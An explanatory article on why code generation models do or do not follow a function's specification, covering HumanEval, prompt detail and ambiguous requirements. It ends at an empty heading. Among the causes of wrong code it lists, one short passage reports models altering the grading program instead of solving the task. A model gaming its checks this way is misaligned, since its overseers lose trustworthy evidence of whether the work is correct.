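# What determines whether code generation models follow a function's specification

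## What it means for code to follow a stated goal

Code generation is the automatic writing of program code from a description, usually in ordinary language. Today, large language models do this. They are programs trained on very large collections of text and code to predict how a piece of text continues. A code model is a language model used to write code from a prompt, the text the model receives. A coding agent is a code model that can also read files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. Code from these systems usually runs, but it does not always do what the person wanted, and these errors can be hard to spot because a wrong function looks much like a right one.

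The simplest case is a single function, a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. In Python, which most research on the question uses, a function starts with a signature, the line that gives its name, its inputs and sometimes their types. A docstring, a comment that describes what the function does, may follow. The body comes next and contains the instructions that the computer carries out. In the standard task, a person supplies the signature and docstring, and the code model writes the body.

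Take a small function called `longest`, with this signature:

```python
def longest(strings: List[str]) -> Optional[str]:
```

It takes a list of strings (pieces of text) and gives back either one string or `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The docstring amounts to three requirements:

1. Return the longest string in the list.
2. If several strings tie for longest, return the one that comes first.
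3. If the list is empty, return `None`.

The docstring also contains three worked examples. An empty list gives nothing, `['a', 'b', 'c']` gives `'a'`, and `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']` gives `'ccc'`.

### How a docstring becomes a function body

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) generated function bodies this way with Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They gave Codex a prompt made up of a header, a signature and a docstring, and let it continue until it started something new, such as another function. The text Codex generated before that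 point was the function's body.

Nothing in this process runs the function or compares it with the docstring. The docstring affects the code only by changing the token scores, and sometimes it does not change them enough. *IntentCoding* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model from 2024, on a task about even numbers. The model wrote a correct check that the input was even, then had to choose a starting number for a loop. Including the user's request in the prompt raised the score of the correct token, `2`, from 0.242 with the request masked out to 0.359. The wrong token, `1`, still scored higher, so the loop started at 1 and included odd numbers.

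Developers have since added more stages of training. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, covers two: fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model writes code and receives a reward if the code does well, for instance by passing tests. Coding agents add the step missing from the bare loop, since they run the code, read the error message and try again. This removes many crashes, but it is much less effective against wrong answers that nobody has thought to check for.

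### Why running without errors is not enough

Chen and colleagues printed eight of Codex's attempts at `longest`. Three are right, and another three crash on an empty list. One of these computes the greatest length before checking whether the list is empty, and another checks whether the list is missing rather than empty. Both give correct answers on every other list.

The last two attempts never crash on a list of strings, and both are wrong. One of them ends like this:

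```python
strings = sorted(strings, key=len)
return strings[-1]
```

This function sorts the strings by length and returns the last one. It always returns a longest string, but when several tie it returns the last of them, which breaks requirement 2. The other attempt sorts alphabetically and returns the last string. It breaks requirement 1 as well, since it returns `'b'` for `['b', 'aaa']`. Both functions give the right result for the empty list and for `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']`, two of the three examples in the docstring. Someone who tested only those two would accept an alphabetical sort as a way to find the longest string.

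For this reason, researchers measure the two separately. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists both the share of programs that compile or load without syntax errors and the share that pass unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs the function on a chosen input and checks the result. The standard behind both measures is functional correctness, which means giving the required output for every allowed input. A function that takes a list of strings has infinitely many possible inputs, so tests can only estimate its functional correctness.

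Codex is an old model, and current models rarely make mistakes this crude in a function this small, but they still make subtler ones. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a one-line request for a function that expands a range such as "3-6" into the list of whole numbers from 3 to 6, and turns a bare number into a list of one. The model's code trims stray spaces, handles the bare number and rejects a reversed range with a clear message, but it crashes with an obscure conversion error on "1-2-3", on an empty string and on "-3-5". Haeri and Ghelichi found omissions like these with every model they tried. Whether the crash on "-3-5" is a bug depends on whether the person wanted negative numbers to work, which is unclear from the request.

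### Intent, specification, code and tests

Intent is what the person wants the function to do, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is the written statement of what the function must do, including any examples and constraints. For `longest`, it is the signature and docstring together. The model writes code from the specification, and a person or another model writes tests from it. Details can get lost at three points: between intent and specification, between specification and code, and between specification and tests.

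A specification can fail to capture what the user wants before any model is involved. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. A typical model returns the first kind of function, so a user who wanted the second gets clean, working code that does the wrong thing. Lahiri adds that only the user can say whether a specification is right, since the intent exists nowhere else. Whether code counts as correct also depends on what the specification includes. If the docstring of `longest` omitted the tie rule and the example `['a', 'b', 'c']`, Codex's sort by length would be a correct solution with the same code.

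In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tried to measure how often code that passes a visible test breaks constraints left out of the prompt. They wrote out 49 short problems in full, then removed some of the constraints. The models saw the shortened prompt and one test that the shortened prompt gave enough information to pass. Hidden tests, which the models did not see, checked the removed constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test in 94.3% of its attempts, but on average 54.5% of those passing solutions broke at least one removed constraint. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%.

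On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet, either every passing solution broke a constraint or none did. When Haing and colleagues cut the words about sorting from a request for the unique elements of a list, no solution returned them in ascending order. When they cut the same constraint from a request for prime factors, every solution met it, because the usual way of factoring a number finds the small factors first. So when a specification omits a constraint, whether the code meets it depends on the model's habitual solution. The percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests go wrong, because they reflect which rules the researchers chose to remove, and no reader could have guessed some of those rules (one was to reverse the string if it contains no letters).

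A gap between specification and code occurs when the prompt includes a requirement and the code violates it. Both of Codex's sorts are examples, since the tie rule was in the docstring. A more recent study, *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), tested six well-known models on four benchmarks. One task was to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a valid subsequence with at least one bracket pair nested inside another. All six models failed, and each wrote a variant of the solution to a much more common exercise, checking whether brackets balance.

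Tests can be too lenient and pass functions that violate the specification, as in the two docstring examples above. They can also be too strict and reject functions that meet it. Sharifloo and colleagues found cases of this in BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries. Some prompts left details open, such as the column names in an output file, but the tests accepted only one choice, so a model had to guess that choice to pass.

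A passing test shows that the code and the test agree on one input. Both can still be far from what the person wanted, particularly if they were written from the same incomplete specification.

### HumanEval

`longest` comes from HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex in 2021. HumanEval made writing a function from its docstring, graded by unit tests, the field's standard task. The researchers wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, where solutions to many published problems were already available. Each problem has a signature, a docstring, a reference solution (an implementation accepted as correct) and an average of 7.7 tests.

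Much earlier work graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this is misleading, because programs that behaved differently from the reference often got higher similarity scores than programs that behaved identically. When graded by tests, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general model it grew out of, solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. Researchers call this kind of measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts per problem.

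Those numbers are now a historical baseline. In OpenAI's *simple evals*, a results table last updated in July 2025, o4-mini scores 99.3% on HumanEval at its highest reasoning setting. The benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models. In the same table, o3 scores 87.4% on it and the older GPT-4o scores 90.2%, although o3 beats GPT-4o on most of the other tests listed, often by a wide margin. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) puts frontier models at 95% or above and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the benchmark. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, considers it likely that HumanEval+, a version with more tests, is affected by contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

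Some of the high scores may therefore be partly due to memorization. Even so, the code that models write for short functions with a complete docstring now closely matches the specification. Michels and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and point out that the benchmarks omit incomplete specifications, which are far more common.

### What can make a function come out wrong

A failed test does not by itself reveal why the code failed. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem about erasing numbers from a sequence, where the rule for erasing a number depends on its position. The problem statement leaves unclear whether the remaining numbers move up after each erasure. For the sequence `[1, 3]`, the answer is YES if they do and NO if they stay put. The two sample cases quoted in the paper, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[7, 7]`, give YES on either reading, so they don't resolve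 the ambiguity. A program that answers NO on `[1, 3]` is wrong, but the failure alone cannot show whether its author was missing a rule or failed to follow one.

At least five different causes can lie behind a wrong function, and they call for different remedies.

- The prompt may lack information. If the tie rule is missing from the docstring of `longest`, no improvement in the model will reliably supply it.
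- The task may be too hard for the model. In 2021 each extra step in a chain of simple text operations cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. By 2025 the hard cases were of another order: Sharifloo and colleagues gave their six models 175 recent competition problems, and 35 defeated all of them.
- Something else in the prompt may mislead the model. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtly buggy code, even when the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence, because the model was able to do better. The term for it is intent misalignment: producing code the user does not want when the model could produce, and could tell apart, the code the user does want.
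- The tests may be at fault. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, used a language model as a judge to sort failures by cause. In 29 of 744 attempts by four recent models (3.9%), the judge traced at least one failure to the task itself, either to an unclear requirement or to an overly rigid test. The judge can err, so the figure is approximate.
- The code may aim at the tests instead of the goal. A body for `longest` that returns `'a'` for one particular list, `'ccc'` for another and `None` for everything else passes all three examples in the docstring and is useless. Michels and colleagues describe a more drastic form, in which models altered the grading program instead of solving the task.

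## How much detail to put in the specification

Prompt writers can do more about missing information than about any other cause of a wrong function. In experiments, adding detail helps up to a point. But studies of "more detail" often mix details about what the function must return with instructions for computing it, which makes long prompts look better than they are.

### From a bare signature to a full description

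Code models that do well on HumanEval often do badly on specialized programming tasks. This might be because the models lack the knowledge or because the prompts lack detail. To distinguish these explanations, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, tried a method called PartialOrderEval, which turns each benchmark problem into 41 prompts with different amounts of detail. They applied it to HumanEval and to 120 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks in C++. Half of the ParEval problems ask for ordinary serial code, and the other half require OpenMP, a programming interface for splitting work among processor cores that share memory.

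All 41 prompts keep the signature and any imports or helper functions, and only the description changes. The shortest prompt has no description. The longest has a step-by-step account of the function, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the reference solution. The other 39 are cut-down versions of that account, made in three ways:

- **Summaries.** A small model, Qwen3-8B, condensed the account to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words, which gives seven prompts.
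- **Paragraph sampling.** The researchers kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs and drew four versions at each level, for 16 prompts.
- **Sentence masking.** They blanked out a continuous block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, at four different positions, for another 16.

Each method gives a scale from less detail to more, and the researchers asked whether pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single attempt, ever falls as detail rises. They tested eight open models from 2024: four from the Qwen2.5-Coder series and four from the Llama 3 series, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size). These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

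| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full account | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's original text | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the gain comes at short lengths. The model scores 79.9% with a 50-word summary and 86.0% with a 100-word summary, the same as with the full account. The drop from 92.1% at 200 words to 86.0% with the full account is a difference of ten problems. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts add redundancy or overload the model, but some of the difference may be due to chance because the model had only one attempt per problem. On the OpenMP tasks, the score rises slowly and is still well below its maximum at 200 words. The serial ParEval tasks show a similar pattern, with scores rising from 80.0% on the original text to 90.0% with a 150-word summary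 and 98.3% with the full account.

The model solved almost half of the OpenMP tasks when given no description, presumably because names such as `prefixSum` and `ifft` identify well-known operations.

Word count turns out to be a poor measure of detail. On HumanEval, prompts that kept 80% of the paragraphs scored 74.7%, below the 50-word summaries, which were far shorter. A summary can keep a trace of every step, while random sampling removes some steps entirely. (In the example that the paper prints, sampling also left the surviving paragraphs out of order, which can't have helped.)

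To find out which details mattered, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the kinds of information in every summary. Nearly all the summaries, however short, stated the goal of the task. Five kinds of detail were much more common in longer summaries: the form of the inputs, the form of the output, the core behaviour, the handling of edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list) and an ordered list of steps. The researchers think these details probably drove the improvement. The evidence is indirect, because they did not remove one kind of detail at a time. The counts also depend on which details Qwen3-8B dropped first to save words.

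### How much of the gain is programming

To produce the full accounts, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a correct function and asked it to describe the function step by step, including all its details. They made sure that the text did not contain the complete solution verbatim, then checked that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could reach a pass@1 of at least 80% with it. Six of the serial prompts and 19 of the OpenMP prompts fell short, so they edited or regenerated those until the model passed. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 96.7% on OpenMP is therefore partly a result of selection, because almost a third of the 60 prompts had been reworked for that model. Other models also did much better with the full accounts than with ParEval's own text, so selection is not the whole explanation.

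A bigger problem for the inference is that a detailed prompt can give away the method. One ParEval task asks for the inverse Fourier transform of a list of complex numbers and supplies a function for the forward transform. The original prompt says what to compute and gives one example. The full account says to flip the sign of each number's imaginary part, run the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the length of the list. The model only has to write those four steps in C++. Writing even the ten-word summary, "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform," requires having already done most of the programming.

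So the rise from 66.7% to 96.7% shows that a fairly small model can write parallel code once somebody supplies the method. It does not show that ParEval's original prompts were under-specified, meaning that they left out something needed to pick the intended function. The finding is useful, but it is little help to someone who turned to a code model because they did not know the method.

Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, ran into the same mixture. They took Python tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten, showed the model its test errors until it produced passing code, and then had it rewrite the original prompt so that the new prompt alone would lead to a correct solution. The four models were all from 2024. The researchers then compared 627 pairs of old and new prompts by hand and counted what the models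 had added:

| Addition | Share of rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| Details of the algorithm, definitions or formulas | 57% |
| Format of inputs and outputs | 44% |
| More examples | 24% |
| Conditions that the result must meet | 23% |
| Which libraries to use, and for what | 19% |
| Which errors to raise, and when | 12% |
| Firmer wording, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |

These figures measure how often an addition appeared in a prompt that worked, but not how much it contributed. The models had also been given passing code when they wrote the additions.

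The largest category contains both kinds of detail. For a task about Jacobsthal numbers, GPT-4o mini added the definition of the sequence: it starts with 0 and 1, and each later term is the previous one plus twice the one before that. Without this definition, a model that has not learned the sequence cannot compute the correct result. For a task about counting divisors, GPT-4o mini added advice to search only up to the square root of the number, which makes the code faster but does not change its output. For a third task, which asked for a number in binary, it added that negative numbers take a minus sign. The original request did not specify this convention, and programming skill alone would not have revealed which convention the tests required.

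### Why the same deletion hurts on one task and not on another

Removing detail from a finished prompt avoids the risk of giving away the solution. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) damaged benchmark prompts in three ways. They removed a single requirement, such as an ordering rule or a limit on a value, replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", or added typos and formatting noise. GPT-5-mini produced 3,651 edited prompts, and ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per prompt.

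The study took its prompts from two very different benchmarks. HumanEval's descriptions average 231 characters. The study also used 1,055 programming competition problems from LiveCodeBench, whose prompts contain a full description, a list of constraints, the input and output formats, and several worked samples.

Removing one requirement lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Typing errors and formatting noise made little difference on either benchmark. Akli and colleagues say the drops were smaller on LiveCodeBench because competition problems give much of their information more than once, so deleting it in one place leaves a copy elsewhere.

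In one of their examples, a LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of `n` distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to `k`. The edit removed the words "distinct positive". Read literally, the shortened problem has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But the prompt still included a sample in which `n` is 5, `k` is 4 and the answer is 18. A careful reader can recover both missing words from this sample, because 18 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, which is the smallest sum only if the numbers must be positive and distinct.

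The contrast is real but probably smaller than it appears from the averages. With the original prompts, the ten models solved about 73% of HumanEval and only 24% of LiveCodeBench, so their LiveCodeBench scores had less room to fall. Removing a requirement lowered scores by about 16% of their original value on HumanEval and 4% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini, which solved 52.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems, lost 4.0 points there. Some of the deleted lines were also limits on input size, and removing those doesn't change the right answer for any input within the limits.

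More recent tests also suggest that examples help when a prompt leaves out information. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened prompts from two benchmarks. Its pass@1 fell from 92.9% to 87.9% on HumanEval+, where the docstrings usually include examples, and from 79.7% to 39.1% on MBPP+, a set of beginner-level Python tasks. They credit the examples in the HumanEval+ prompts with making up for part of the missing text. The MBPP+ edits came from a different study and could remove more than one requirement, so examples may not account for the whole difference.

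A function's name is also part of this redundancy. In the vaguer HumanEval prompts, `intersperse` became `place_between` and its parameter `delimeter` (the benchmark's spelling) became `filler`. To separate the effects of naming and wording, Akli and colleagues also tested a version with a reworded docstring and the original function name. Averaged over the ten models, the rewording lowered scores by 3.9 points and the renaming lowered them by another 3.2.

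Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points to rewording and 9.1 to renaming. The researchers take results like this as a sign that small models rely on names to retrieve memorized solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 does not fit that explanation, because it is a large model that gained 0.6 points from rewording and then lost 7.3 to renaming. CodeLlama-34B showed the opposite pattern, losing 9.7 points to rewording and recovering 3.6 with the new names. One problem is worth 0.6 points here, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, a familiar and accurate name is about the easiest detail to include in a specification.

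### Can deleting text fix code?

In the study by Akli and colleagues, average performance on LiveCodeBench barely changed because the problems models newly solved nearly offset those they newly failed. After one requirement was removed, the average model solved 29 problems it had failed before and failed 39 it had solved. With vaguer wording, it solved 41 new problems and failed 43 it had solved. On HumanEval, by contrast, removing a requirement led the average model to solve about 5 new problems and fail 24 it had solved.

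The researchers argue that many of the fixes work by removing certain words, names or numbers that were steering the model toward a memorized solution that does not fit the problem. Without these cues, they say, the model works from the structure of the problem instead.

In their main example, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city, given the length of each road and only one route between any two cities. Traveling every road out and back would cover the total length twice. But the trip doesn't have to return to its starting city, so it can skip the route from its last city back to its first. This saves the most distance when those two cities are as far apart as possible. A program can find them with two breadth-first searches (BFS), which explore outward from a starting point. The first search starts at any city and finds the city farthest from it. The second starts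 from that city and finds the other end of the longest route.

With the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the length of the longest single road instead of the longest route. In the sample case, the roads add up to 9, the longest route is 7 and the longest road is 4, so the correct answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11, but the faulty code returned 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. The edit removed one line, saying that no road is longer than 10⁹. Claude then wrote the two searches and passed. Akli and colleagues believe that the large number, together with a note in the sample warning of overflow (a number growing too large for its storage), led the model toward the wrong formula.

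That may be true, but a single pair of outputs can't establish it. The edit could remove only one requirement, so the overflow warning presumably stayed in the prompt. More importantly, each model wrote one solution per prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Repeating the same prompt should therefore give the same code, but changing even an irrelevant word shifts the scores and can lead to different code, much as random sampling would.

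Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and an edit to the prompt doesn't change *p*. The chance that the original prompt fails and the edited one succeeds (a fix) is (1 − *p*) × *p*. The chance of the reverse (a breakage) is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is the same. Such an edit should therefore produce about as many fixes as breakages, as vaguer wording did on LiveCodeBench. Removing a requirement did somewhat worse, with 387 breakages and 294 fixes across the ten models.

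Akli and colleagues acknowledge that small changes may reflect this kind of variation and call their study exploratory. Their main defence is that the same problems improved in several models. Vaguer wording fixed 69 problems in at least two models, and removing a requirement fixed 27. But if each model's fixes had been spread at random over the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 31 problems, respectively, would have improved in at least two models. These chance figures should be higher, because the same problems tend to be borderline for different models. The researchers also report that fixes outnumber breakages by more than three to one within these groups, but they chose the groups for having at least two fixes.

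Repeated sampling is the way to settle the matter, since it estimates *p* before and after the edit. Richter and Papadakis, the second of whom also worked on the earlier study, drew up to 25 solutions per prompt from three other models, using the same shortened versions of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. For LiveCodeBench they kept only the 182 problems published since January 2025. Pass@1 changed as follows:

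| Model | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.0 points | −2.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −12.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 points | −2.6 points |

All six changes are losses, and they are again smaller on LiveCodeBench. These results support the redundancy explanation and contradict the idea that leaving out requirements is harmless or helpful on average. The averages could still hide a few prompts in which one line misleads the model. Testing for this would require many samples on each suspect problem, with and without the line. Anyone whose prompt keeps producing the same wrong function can run a similar test by rewording the suspect line, generating several solutions from each version and comparing how many are right.

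There is better evidence that some added detail does not reliably help. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared 360 combinations of model, programming language and prompting method, varying how specific the system prompt was (the standing instructions that come before the user's request). More specific system prompts did not consistently improve the code, except in Java when the prompt also contained relevant examples.

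### Details that a coding agent cannot look up

A detailed specification seems to help even coding agents that can look many things up for themselves. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 381 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. Of 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with only 7% of the problem statements in two widely used benchmarks. When the researchers cut the benchmark requests down to match, seven current models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average.

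With four of the models, the researchers then removed one type of information at a time. For bug reports, removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the computer environment and miscellaneous extras lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of what the program should have done lowered it by another 8.0 points (between 7.1 and 8.9 for each model). Rewriting the requests in a casual style made no significant difference.

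This pattern makes sense if an agent can often reproduce a failure and inspect the environment itself, while the user may be the only one who knows the desired behaviour. If a user reports only that a function crashes on an empty list, the agent can't tell from the report whether the function should return `None`, return zero or raise a clearer error. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, which added 3.4 points on average, although the effect was statistically clear for only one of the four models. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at guessing missing details.

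Leaving out detail can also raise the cost without making the result worse. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five tasks, with 15 repeats for each combination of specification and reasoning effort. Cutting the full eight-section specifications to a heading and a user story (a short account of who wants the change and why) raised the cost by 29.7%, with a 90% credible interval of 5% to 59%. On one task the cost more than doubled. The share of solved tasks did not measurably change, but the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear.

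The full specifications described the desired behaviour in both general statements and concrete cases. For example, one specification required a coordinate's data type to stay the same after an operation called stacking, then gave a small dataset with an `i4` coordinate that must still be `i4` after stacking. When Smékal removed the concrete cases, the agent took 7.0% more turns to finish. The increase was 20.1% at the model's lowest reasoning setting and 2.1% at its highest. Removing the section of general success criteria had no measurable effect, but the functional requirements elsewhere in the specification covered the same points, so this result doesn't show that general statements are useless.

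### What to write first and when to stop

A specification should first give the function a name that describes the operation and state what it returns for an ordinary input, including the types and exact format. It should then cover the cases where two competent programmers might choose differently, such as ties, empty inputs, negative numbers and errors. It should also define any term the model may not know. A bug report should describe the desired behaviour before giving logs and version numbers.

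Each further sentence can be judged by whether it would change the output for some allowed input, as "Return the first of several tied strings" would. "Loop through the list once" would not, so it belongs in the specification only if the user cares about speed or how the code is written. The right length depends on the function. The HumanEval curve flattens at around 100 words because those functions are simple, but a function with twelve separate rules needs all twelve in its specification.

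If a model still fails with a complete specification, adding the steps of a method is a reasonable next move, as the ParEval results show. But whoever writes the steps then has to make sure they are correct.

An important rule is worth stating twice, once in prose and once as an example. Prose covers every input but can be misread, and an example removes that doubt for only one input. The two have to agree, since contradictory descriptions lowered scores even more than incomplete ones in the MBPP+ tests. Examples seem to be underused. Midolo and colleagues surveyed 50 developers, and although most rated examples useful, fewer than half added them to at least a quarter of their prompts.

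The most informative examples are the ones where a likely misreading would give a different answer, and they can later serve as unit tests. The docstring of `longest` states that the first of several tied strings wins, and it shows that `['a', 'b', 'c']` gives `'a'`. Without the statement, this example would still rule out code that returns the last tied string, but not code that returns the alphabetically first one, which is also `'a'`. Adding the example that `['b', 'a']` gives `'b'` would rule that out too.

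## Finding and repairing unclear requirements

A detailed specification can still be unclear. Research on software requirements most often reports three defects: incompleteness, ambiguity and contradiction. All three lead to incorrect functions, so a test may fail because the specification didn't contain enough information to determine what the person wanted.

### Three ways to damage `longest`

A specification is incomplete if it does not determine what the function should do for every kind of allowed input. Deleting the tie rule and the example `['a', 'b', 'c']` from the docstring of `longest` makes the specification incomplete, because the remaining text does not determine the result for `['b', 'a']`.

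A specification is ambiguous if its wording has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose the tie rule becomes "if several strings tie, return the first in order". "In order" could mean list order or alphabetical order. For `['b', 'a']`, list order gives `'b'` and alphabetical order gives `'a'`. The three examples in the docstring fit both readings, so they don't resolve the ambiguity.

A specification is contradictory if no function can satisfy all of its statements. The docstring might keep the tie rule but include an example that breaks it, in which `['a', 'b', 'c']` gives `'c'`.

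These categories overlap, since missing information also leaves several readings open. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, treat omission as a kind of ambiguity and give a definition that covers both. A requirement is ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible readings of it, *I* and *I′*, describe functions *F<sub>I</sub>* and *F<sub>I′</sub>* such that *F<sub>I</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *F<sub>I′</sub>*(*x*) for some input *x*.

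The input *x* is the useful part of this definition because it is a concrete case where two sensible programmers would return different results. For both the incomplete and the ambiguous versions of `longest`, `['b', 'a']` is such an input. If no such input exists, the vague wording is harmless.

### How far scores fall

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, tested all three defects on HumanEval and on the 974 beginner-level Python tasks of MBPP. GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each task description. Five researchers judged 85% of these versions to be something a real user might write, and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the others by hand.

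Seven models released between 2023 and 2024 each wrote one solution per description, which the researchers graded with the benchmarks' original tests. These are the pass@1 scores on HumanEval:

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3% | 48.8% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
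| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 56.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6% | 53.0% | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 4.3% |

Larbi and colleagues summarize the effect of unclear descriptions as a 20 to 40% drop in performance. That understates the effect of contradictions, which lowered these models' HumanEval scores by 33.5 to 77.5 percentage points, or 61 on average. On MBPP, GPT-4's score fell from 38.6% to 10.4% with incomplete descriptions, 15.6% with ambiguous ones and 8.4% with contradictory ones.

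The faulty code usually ran. On the contradictory HumanEval descriptions, 95% of GPT-4's solutions ran without an error, and 89% ran but failed at least one test.

The researchers also tested whether the models could spot the defects. They mixed 300 original descriptions with 300 damaged ones and asked each model to label every description clear or unclear. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and around 0 for guessing. Scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.47 on HumanEval and from −0.10 to 0.45 on MBPP. If a model mislabeled clear and unclear descriptions equally often, a coefficient of 0.47 would mean about 74% of its labels were right, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models found contradictions easiest to identify and ambiguity hardest. When the researchers asked for explanations, the models almost always pointed to something irrelevant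 or gave an unclear answer.

### When obedient code fails the tests

These experiments change the specification but keep the original tests. When the changed specification omits or contradicts a requirement, several functions may be reasonable, but the tests accept only the original one. Part of the drop in scores is therefore due to lost information rather than a failure to follow instructions.

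Some of the edited descriptions are clear but describe a different function. HumanEval's `flip_case` swaps upper and lower case, so `'Hello'` becomes `'hELLO'`. In the "contradictory" version, lowercase letters become capitals and existing capitals stay as they are, so the result is `'HELLO'`. Another edit requires the length of a string "in string format" and changes the return type in the signature to match, but the original tests check for a number.

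A model that follows either of these descriptions fails. To pass, it would have to ignore part of the text and guess the original problem, or remember it from training. So GPT-4's 6.7% partly reflects how often it followed the edited text. The incomplete descriptions can leave out too much for any programmer to recover the intended function. For example, one MBPP task originally asked for "the n smallest items from a dataset", and the shortened version asks for "items from a dataset".

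Yang and colleagues used a stricter method. Their benchmark, Orchid, contains four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. The ambiguity comes from a word with two meanings, a grammatical structure with two readings, a phrase with two meanings or a missing detail. For 328 of the tasks, human reviewers kept a version only if the original behaviour was still a plausible reading. One task is to shift the digits of a number in a circle, and its ambiguous version omits the direction, so shifting 123 by one place could give 312 or 231.

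The drops in this study were much smaller. GPT-4 started at 72.7% on HumanEval+, close to its score in the earlier study by Larbi and colleagues, and fell by 3.7 to 12.6 points depending on the type of ambiguity. In the earlier study, ambiguous descriptions lowered its score by 39.0 points. The two studies differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the earlier drop came from descriptions that no longer identified the original function.

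Across six models and all the tasks, scores in Orchid fell by an average of 7.2 points. Nearly half of that fall comes from GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench. GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points there on every type of ambiguity, including one that hardly affected the other models on that benchmark. Such a uniform drop looks more like a technical problem than an effect of ambiguity. Without those results, the average fall is about 4.4 points.

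Code that follows the other plausible reading still fails Orchid's tests, so Yang and colleagues also compared the solutions with one another. They had each model write five solutions per description and counted how often two of them produced different test results. For Qwen2.5-Coder on the HumanEval+ tasks, 5.7% of pairs differed with the original descriptions and 22.1% with the ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 6.8% to 17.5%. Disagreement between solutions is therefore a sign that a description may be ambiguous, and it can be detected without knowing the intended answer.

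### Repairing a specification by asking

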